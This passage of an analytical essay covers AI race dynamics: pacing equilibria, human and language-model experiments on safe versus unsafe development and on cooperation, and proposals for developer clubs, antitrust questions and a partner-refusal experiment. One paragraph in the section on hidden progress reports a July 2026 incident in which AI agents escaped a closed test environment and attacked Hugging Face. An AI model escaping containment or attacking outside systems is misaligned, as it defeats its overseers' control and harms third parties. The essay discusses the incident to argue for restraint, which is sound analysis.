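| 12% | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

At the two middle rates, both firms would prefer slowing down together to racing. But if only one slows down, the other takes the lead and the disaster rate stays the same.

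In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, and then both advance at the pace of safety. The leader accepts this because racing ahead would endanger its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a version based on reciprocity rather than partner selection, in which both firms pace until one breaks the pattern, and then race forever.

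Restraint is harder to achieve once development has passed the safety level. At a disaster rate of 9 percent, two equally capable firms above that level would pause only if safety could catch up within about 15 months. Otherwise they would keep racing, because existing models remain dangerous during a pause. Faster safety research helps because pacing then means giving up less growth. If the safety level rose at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the two limits would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2.5 and 5 percent.

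The model also assumes that both firms know the disaster rate. If one estimates it at 3 percent and the other at 12 percent, they disagree about whether to slow down, and offering a partnership would not resolve that. Neither firm counts harm to the public, although Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they did.

### When progress is hidden

A firm can only respond to what it sees, and developers often have unreleased models that are more capable than their released ones. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before a new capability becomes visible. During this delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts.

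In the example with a 9 percent disaster rate, pacing can last if the delay is about six years or less. At 6 percent, it can last only if the delay is under eleven months. Above 10 percent, pacing can last with any delay, because the danger alone is enough reason to hold back. But with any delay, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, even at high disaster rates. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by revealing progress before release, for example by giving outside evaluators permanent access.

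This version of the model assumes that a capability creates risk only once a firm deploys it, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that unreleased models can be dangerous too. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95 percent of these agents ran on an internal research model. If unreleased models can cause a disaster, a firm that builds a lead in secret may not survive to benefit from it, which gives it a further reason to hold back. Its rivals may also learn of the danger too late.

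### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play as competing companies, in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved the player forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved the player forward one and a half steps and earned more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

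A player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which she had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If both players made the same choice in every round, their average earnings would be as follows:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
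| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Unsafe development was common even at the highest risk.

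The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. When the two players were level and the participant had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds that she would play unsafe next by about 85 percent. The payoffs in the table may explain why. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player with a consistently safe rival earns more by staying safe than by always playing unsafe, but with an unsafe rival she earns far more by playing unsafe too.

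The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After both players had played safe, people were less likely to switch to unsafe the further ahead they were, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han present all these patterns as exploratory associations rather than proof of cause.

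Participants could not choose or refuse a partner, and each risked only her own earnings, so the experiment does not test selective cooperation under a shared catastrophe. It does show how quickly distrust could spread between two rivals. (*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has language models play it.)

### Promises to develop safely

Players in that experiment had no way to promise safe development. Han, who also worked on the commitment models described earlier, and other colleagues studied companies that can make such promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between companies for dominance in some field. Punishing everyone who takes risks can leave society worse off. The experiment's payoffs illustrate how this might happen. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players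 earn 61 each if both play unsafe and 59 if both play safe, so a fine that forced them to play safe would leave both slightly worse off.

The model's alternative is to let companies choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely. Those that sign and then break it face sanctions from either the other companies or an institution. In short races, such agreements led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario studied.

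With the payoffs above and a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player who broke her promise to a safe partner would earn 109 instead of 59, so the sanction would have to exceed 50. But two such players would have little reason to sign an agreement, since they earn more by racing. That is harmless if they bear all the risk themselves, but if their race also endangers everyone else, companies may decline to sign agreements that other people need.

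In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. These developers would respond to a failure by contributing more, whereas outcome-based cooperators respond by turning partners away.

### Who refused whom in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was a visible failure, and it changed what the heads of AI companies said in public. In September, Amodei cited the attack and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI) as his two reasons to slow down. He proposed three steps. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only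 to the first.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that step. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only that "Dario is right". Neither reply endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman followed Amodei's example, much as people in the experiment followed their opponents, but in the safer direction. Neither Altman nor Musk said his company would withhold anything from a developer that kept evaluators out.

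Amodei did support refusing to supply China with advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he would maintain these restrictions even while seeking cooperation, so a Chinese developer could not get the chips by letting evaluators in. The restrictions might therefore slow a rival down without giving it a reason to contribute.

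Anthropic had already made its restraint more conditional. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This makes some sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because only a leader's pause reduces the risk. But if several developers are about equally capable and all follow this rule, none of them will pause. The policy makes Anthropic's contribution depend on its rivals but withholds nothing from them.

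On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes the accord's four elements: monitoring a model's capabilities, an internal verification team, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The accord sets no deadlines and no consequences for failing to comply. Nvidia could in principle refuse to sell chips to careless developers, but none of the four elements calls for that.

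By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further on its own. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had been working inside the company since mid-October. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can help to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. These steps contribute to reducing the shared risk, but again none of them involves refusing a partner.

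The evaluators could still make partner selection possible by identifying careless developers, so that others know whom to refuse. They need enough access and independence to do this. Thezvi argues that developers have not granted all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Companies that relied on the same evaluators would also share those evaluators' mistakes, just as users of a shared list of free riders would share its errors.

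### The case for a club

Careful developers could go beyond promises and form a club like the one Nordhaus proposed for the climate. Members would accept evaluators and limits on their pace of development. They and their supporters would deny some commercial advantage to companies that did not accept these terms.

A self-interested developer joins only if the benefits of membership outweigh what it loses by holding back, unless its own restraint is likely to decide whether a catastrophe happens. That loss can be large. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Reliable access to computing power or large customers might make up for the loss, but early access to a rival's safety methods hardly would.

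The club would therefore do best to share incident reports and safety methods with everyone and reserve commercial advantages for members. For example, governments could buy only from developers that admit evaluators, and cloud providers could give those developers priority. This would give careless companies a reason to change without making them more dangerous in the meantime.

A club might also work before it refuses anyone, because developers might become more careful in order to qualify, like the participants in Page and colleagues' regrouping experiment. This depends on whether outsiders lose enough by staying out and whether members would enforce the rules against a profitable partner.

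### Outsiders who race on

A club that slows down may lose its lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new models between mid-October and mid-November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. It also reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Slowing down can still serve its purpose if the club loses some of its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower at full speed adds no risk until it overtakes the leader. Suppose the club is six months ahead and halves its speed. Outsiders catch up after a year, during which the club makes six months' worth of its normal progress, so safety research gains six months. A complete pause would gain the same six months, because outsiders would catch up in half the time. The club can therefore gain as much time as its lead, but after that it needs the outsiders'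 cooperation or some way to slow them down.

The reply fails if a careless developer can cause a catastrophe even with a less capable model. A single developer outside the club could then cause one, however well the members behave. The club could still reduce the risk, though not eliminate it. If each of eight careless developers had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance would be 57 percent. If seven of them became perfectly careful, it would fall to 10 percent. Every additional member helps in this case, and there is no sharp threshold. But because no member's contribution is decisive, each has less reason of its own to join.

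### Clubs that protect their members

Critics suspect that the leading companies mainly want to keep newcomers out. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only established companies could afford the rules Amodei proposes. It reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation, which a small developer could not match. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous and that regulation can change it, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning.

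Strict cooperators in the model accept anyone who contributes, which suggests a way to tell a club from a cartel, since a cartel also turns away newcomers who would contribute. To answer its critics, a club could publish its conditions, admit every developer that meets them, and let someone outside the club decide who qualifies. It could also limit the strictest rules to the most capable models and subsidise evaluation for small developers. Some suspicion would remain, because the founding members would still have shaped the conditions to suit their existing practices.

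Competition law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight explains that authorities could treat an agreement to slow development as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing American exemptions offer only partial protection. On September 21, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI, possibly harming paying subscribers. Jointly cutting off a rival's chips or customers would probably look worse.

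Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials were also mostly sceptical, but that several said the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. A 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity offers a precedent by allowing competitors to share technical information about threats, but it does not settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating that question.

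Sharing incident reports and safety methods, which a club of developers should not withhold anyway, is least likely to violate competition law. Agreements that restrict competition are more likely to violate it, including those that would give the club its power over outsiders. Companies can avoid part of the problem by acting separately. For example, a cloud provider that decides by itself to serve only developers with outside evaluators makes no agreement with its competitors, although it may lose business to less strict ones.

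Governments can impose conditions that companies may not agree to among themselves. Amodei now wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing, and evaluators, limits AI self-improvement, and sets rules for the pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Either law would apply to careless developers whether or not anyone chose them as partners. Neither would cover developers in other countries, so governments would have to choose, as the companies do, between holding back alone, racing, and finding something they can withhold.

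## AI agents that choose partners

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Many now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and some recruit other agents to help them. AI agents fit the main model better than AI companies do. There can be thousands of agents, so one that refuses a partner can find another. Owners can also replace an agent that earns little with a copy of one that earns more, which works much like imitation in the model.

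To act as selective cooperators, AI agents would have to contribute, recognise free riders and refuse to join them. Researchers have mostly tested whether agents contribute, and know much less about which partners agents refuse.

### Paying the same at any risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models play Milinski and colleagues' game, again with six players, ten rounds, 40 units each and a target of 120. If a group misses the target, its members risk losing everything they have kept. The models saw all earlier contributions, but they could not choose their partners or refuse to play in any of the 3,950 games.

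The study used five models of the kind that companies might run in large numbers. Six copies of each model played together in 110 games, at risks from zero to certainty. A group does best on average by contributing nothing if the risk is below one half, and exactly 120 if it is above one half, or 20 each if the players share equally. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
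|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Every model except Grok contributed about 20 at every positive risk. People had responded much more strongly to the level of risk. Half of the human groups reached the target at a risk of 90 percent, and none did at 10 percent. A very cautious player might pay 20 to avoid even a small chance of losing everything. But every model except Luna also paid when there was no risk and the payments helped nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the others can explain those payments.

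Part of this is due to the instructions, which used the word "must" for reaching the group's target and didn't give the players a goal of their own. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk, but still about 20 at a risk of 10 percent. With this wording, only Luna switched from a low contribution at 10 percent risk (7.7 on average) to the fair share at 90 percent.

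When asked separately whether contributing the fair share or nothing would earn more, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly. They changed their answers as the risk changed but kept their contributions the same.

To be a selective cooperator, an agent has to take its partners into account, but it can ignore the risk, since strict and outcome-based cooperators always contribute too.

### Partners who pay nothing, and one who stops too soon

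Huynh and colleagues tested how the models reacted to partners by putting one model in a group with five scripted players. In some games the scripted players never contributed, so the group was certain to fail. In others they contributed 4 every round, so the group was certain to succeed. In both cases the model's best response was to contribute nothing, but every model contributed something.

Contributing early may be a reasonable way to find out what the others will do, but it is harder to defend contributing after the outcome is settled. Claude, Gemini and Luna almost stopped contributing at that point, while Qwen and Grok wasted another 8 to 16 units per game on average. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best choice was to contribute the fair share.

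Claude, Gemini and Luna seem able to use a group's history to stop contributing when contributions no longer matter. A selective cooperator has to use this information before joining a group.

Some bad partners would be hard to spot. Qwen typically contributed its fair share of 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When a group needed one more round of fair shares to reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing in 92 percent of cases, while Gemini did so in 0.1 percent. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups reached it. A single missing contribution of 2 could leave a group short of the 120 it needed.

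Groups of Claude or Grok agents coped better with the same replacement because they contributed more than necessary. Huynh and colleagues calculated that 92 percent of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen would have succeeded if Qwen had contributed 2 in the last round instead of nothing.

An agent that refused only partners who never paid would accept Qwen, which pays about 18 of its 20 units. An agent that refused anyone who had paid less than a fair share would refuse Qwen, but only after a complete game. Grok wasted most of its own money, but it would be a popular partner because one Grok agent was enough for five Qwen agents to reach the target in most games. Its partners might then take advantage of it, as Luna did by contributing only 10.5 units alongside five Grok agents.

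### Why the size of the population matters

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents copied others that earned more. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to the others in its groups. In a population of 30, selection favoured Qwen when the risk was 10 percent, but when it was 50 or 90 percent, it favoured Gemini, which almost always contributed exactly the fair share.

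A simplified example shows why the size matters. Suppose that one agent contributes 18, all the others contribute 20, and the risk is 90 percent. The group with the low contributor always misses the target by 2, and all other groups succeed. The average payoffs are then:

| Population | Agent that contributes 18 | Agents that contribute 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 16.9 |

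In a population of six, everyone is in the same failing group, and the low contributor has slightly more left to lose. Others therefore copy it even though it caused the failure, which is the single-group problem described earlier. In a population of 30, most fair-share agents are in groups without the low contributor and keep their 20 units. In the full calculation, the advantage shifted to Gemini at a population of seven or eight.

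An owner who runs six agents together and keeps copying the best earner could therefore end up with agents that make the group fail. At a risk of 90 percent, groups succeeded in 47 percent of games after selection in the population of six, compared with 76 percent if the owner picked a model at random. It was less certain which models would win when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the five models.

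### Language models in an AI race

In another game, risk did affect some models' choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models play the two-company race that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. People chose it 56 percent of the time, and the three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time.

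The opponent's last move was the best predictor of choices by people and Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the two companies, and for two of the Gemini models, it was the maximum risk.

The study then had GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano play in races of three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, those rates rose to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 85 percent of the time, regardless of its position. Neither model could avoid a reckless rival, because players could not choose their opponents.

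Plausible choices do not prove that a model understands the game. In a separate test on the rules of the race, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out the next state correctly only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. A model like this could perhaps follow the outcome-based rule, which requires only the last result and a list of known free riders, but it could hardly judge whether a particular group was worth joining.

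### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Agents can identify free riders only if they have a record of what others have done. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such records with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six language models, told to maximise their own points, played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the table, 0 percent is what players would earn if everyone defected, and 100 percent is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after simulated selection had favoured the models that earned more.

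| Arrangement | How it works | Result | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember recent rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Simple reputation | Partners change, but players see each partner's recent moves | 32% | – |
| Detailed reputation | Players also see how their partners' earlier partners behaved | 23% | – |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator act for them, depending on how many others do | 70% | 100% |
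| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% | 100% |

The poor result for reputation seems discouraging for selective cooperation. The models nearly always defected against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

However, Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, and agents could not refuse them. An agent that met a known free rider could protect itself only by free riding too, which damaged its own record and gave its next partner a reason to defect. An agent that could refuse partners would avoid this problem, so reputation might work better with partner choice than it did in this study.

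Mediation and contracts resemble the commitments described earlier. A mediator can contribute on a player's behalf only if enough others have signed up, and a contract can make free riders compensate the rest. Both worked well without partner selection. The models proposed the terms and voted on them, but the researchers' software enforced the result, which someone would have to do outside the laboratory.

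Models in this study almost always defected when they met only once, whereas most models in the collective-risk game contributed even when there was no risk. This may be partly because their instructions differed.

Some models also react less than people do to changes of partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner but 29 percent when partners kept changing. Most language models either stayed highly cooperative or cooperated more when partners changed. An agent that cooperates with everyone cannot protect itself from free riders unless it can refuse them as partners.

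### Agents that do choose

Experiments with simpler learning programs have shown that partner choice can make selfish agents cooperate. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) used agents that learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards in a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every agent saw the others' last moves and picked a partner. When partners were random instead, all the agents learned to defect.

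Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first. After about 2,500 rounds of training, they had begun to pick cooperative partners, but only to exploit them. They then learned to defect against defectors, and after about 10,000 rounds, mutual cooperation was the most common result. By then, 90 percent of the partners they picked had cooperated in their previous game.

At one stage, agents that always cooperated earned the most. Agents that retaliated against a defector looked like defectors in the next round, so others picked them less often. As with strict and unconditional cooperators, some agents lost earnings by discouraging free riders while others benefited. Refusing to play might have avoided part of this loss, but agents had to play when picked. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes a later study in which learning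 agents also used partner selection successfully in a changing environment.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested partner choice among language models by placing eight agents in a network for 16 rounds. A cooperating agent paid 5 cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. After each round, agents could drop a neighbour or add a new one, having seen that agent's last move. In groups that mixed four small models, Mistral cooperated at least 94 percent of the time and Phi3 at most 37 percent. When all eight agents ran on the same model, networks of cooperative models gained links, while networks of the less cooperative Gemma3 lost them.

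Agents could change their links in every condition, so the study cannot show whether changing links made them more cooperative. It also had no threshold or shared risk. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) varied whether agents could exclude each other. Its language-model agents played a public goods game in groups of four and could gossip about each other. Contributions rose over time, but adding ostracism to gossip made no significant difference.

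Agents may also choose partners for reasons unrelated to the partners' past behaviour. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick one of six agents to help with a task. They told the model that the six were equally capable and differed only in personality, which a short profile described. In 150 trials, the model picked the conscientious candidate 103 times, the imaginative one 33 times and the anxious, vigilant one 14 times.

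In another 225 trials, the choosing agent had a personality of its own. It picked the candidate with the matching personality in 11 percent of those trials, less often than chance. Across all 375 trials, the choosing agent never picked the candidate whose profile began "very warm, cooperative, and accommodating".

The tasks offered no opportunity to free ride, so this does not show that agents would avoid cooperators in a collective-risk dilemma. Still, a few words in a profile can largely decide which partner an agent chooses, so a free rider that could write its own profile might call itself conscientious.

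### Excluding a group instead of a free rider

An agent may refuse partners because of the group they belong to. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. After ten rounds of sharing points, each agent split ten more points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

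On the OpenAI models, the group name alone typically led agents to give their own group about 2 points more than the other. On 11 of the 15 models, the gap grew by another 3.5 to 8 points when agents had seen the groups favour their own members. The favouritism also extended to newcomers they knew only by group name. It almost disappeared when agents saw a history of equal treatment, and it reversed when they had seen their own group favour the other group.

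A person's record can override this bias. When the member of the agent's own group had been stingy and the outsider generous, 11 of the 15 models favoured the outsider, but the four smallest still favoured their own group. Small models are cheap to run in large numbers, so their bias may matter more in practice than one would expect from their limited abilities.

In a collective-risk dilemma, agents that reject partners by label would break up many groups of contributors. Suppose that everyone in a large population contributes, but half are labelled Circle and half Square, and agents refuse to join anyone with the other label. If groups of eight are drawn at random, an agent would find seven acceptable companions in fewer than one draw in a hundred. In a population with free riders, the agent would also accept those who share its label.

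An agent's model can sometimes be useful evidence of how it will behave, because copies of the same model often behave alike. An agent that refused every copy of Qwen in the game of Huynh and colleagues would have avoided many failures. But when the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen contributed about 35 units instead of 18, and its groups reached the target. A record of what a particular agent has done is therefore much better evidence than the name of its model.

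### The missing experiment

None of these studies let language models refuse partners in a collective-risk dilemma. An experiment could allow this, using the running example of groups of eight with a threshold of five. Some agents would follow scripts, so the researchers would know who free rides. Every other agent would see its companions' records and its own last result, then decide whether to join and whether to contribute. One refusal would dissolve the group and give every member a payoff of zero.

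If the records are complete and the other companions contribute, an agent could do better than either kind of selective cooperator by counting free riders:

| Free riders among the seven companions | Payoff from joining and contributing | Strict cooperator | Outcome-based cooperator | Agent that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Joins | Joins | Joins |
| 1 to 3 | 8 | Refuses | Refuses only after a failure | Joins |
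| 4 or more | −4 | Refuses | Refuses only after a failure | Refuses |

The researchers should offer agents the same groups after a success and after a failure, and decide the earlier result at random. Agents that refused one to three free riders only after a failure would be following the outcome-based rule. Some of the failures should occur without any free riders, to test whether agents become selective even when no free rider was to blame. The experiment also needs a version in which agents cannot refuse groups, to show whether being able to refuse improves the results.

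Changing the conditions would then show what the refusals depend on:

| What changes | What an agent that weighs its payoffs would do | What no change in behaviour would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold M rises from 5 to 7 | Accept only one free rider instead of three | It follows a fixed rule |
| Cost c rises from 2 to 5, with incomplete records | Join only if success is more than 58 percent likely, instead of 33 percent | It ignores what a failure would cost |
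| Outside option falls from 0 to −2, with incomplete records | Join if success is more than 17 percent likely | It refuses free riders even when refusal offers less protection |
| Identification probability q falls | Treat a clean record as weaker evidence | It mistakes missing information for good behaviour |

The identification probability needs particular care with AI agents because copies of one model may all miss the same free rider. The experiment should therefore compare groups of copies with groups that mix different models.

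Researchers could give agents arbitrary group names to see whether the agents refuse outsiders with good records or accept free riders from their own group. *SODE* (2026) measures discrimination by subtracting an agent's cooperation rate with exploitative partners from its rate with generous ones. Researchers could compare refusal rates in the same way, first between partners with good and bad records and then between partners inside and outside the agent's group.

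Finally, the researchers could let agents copy those that earn more, in populations of eight and of 100. In the population of eight, an agent that refuses a group has no other to join, so selective cooperators should have little advantage. If free riders took over the population of 100 as well, even though agents could recognise them, the agents would be refusing too rarely or refusing the wrong partners.
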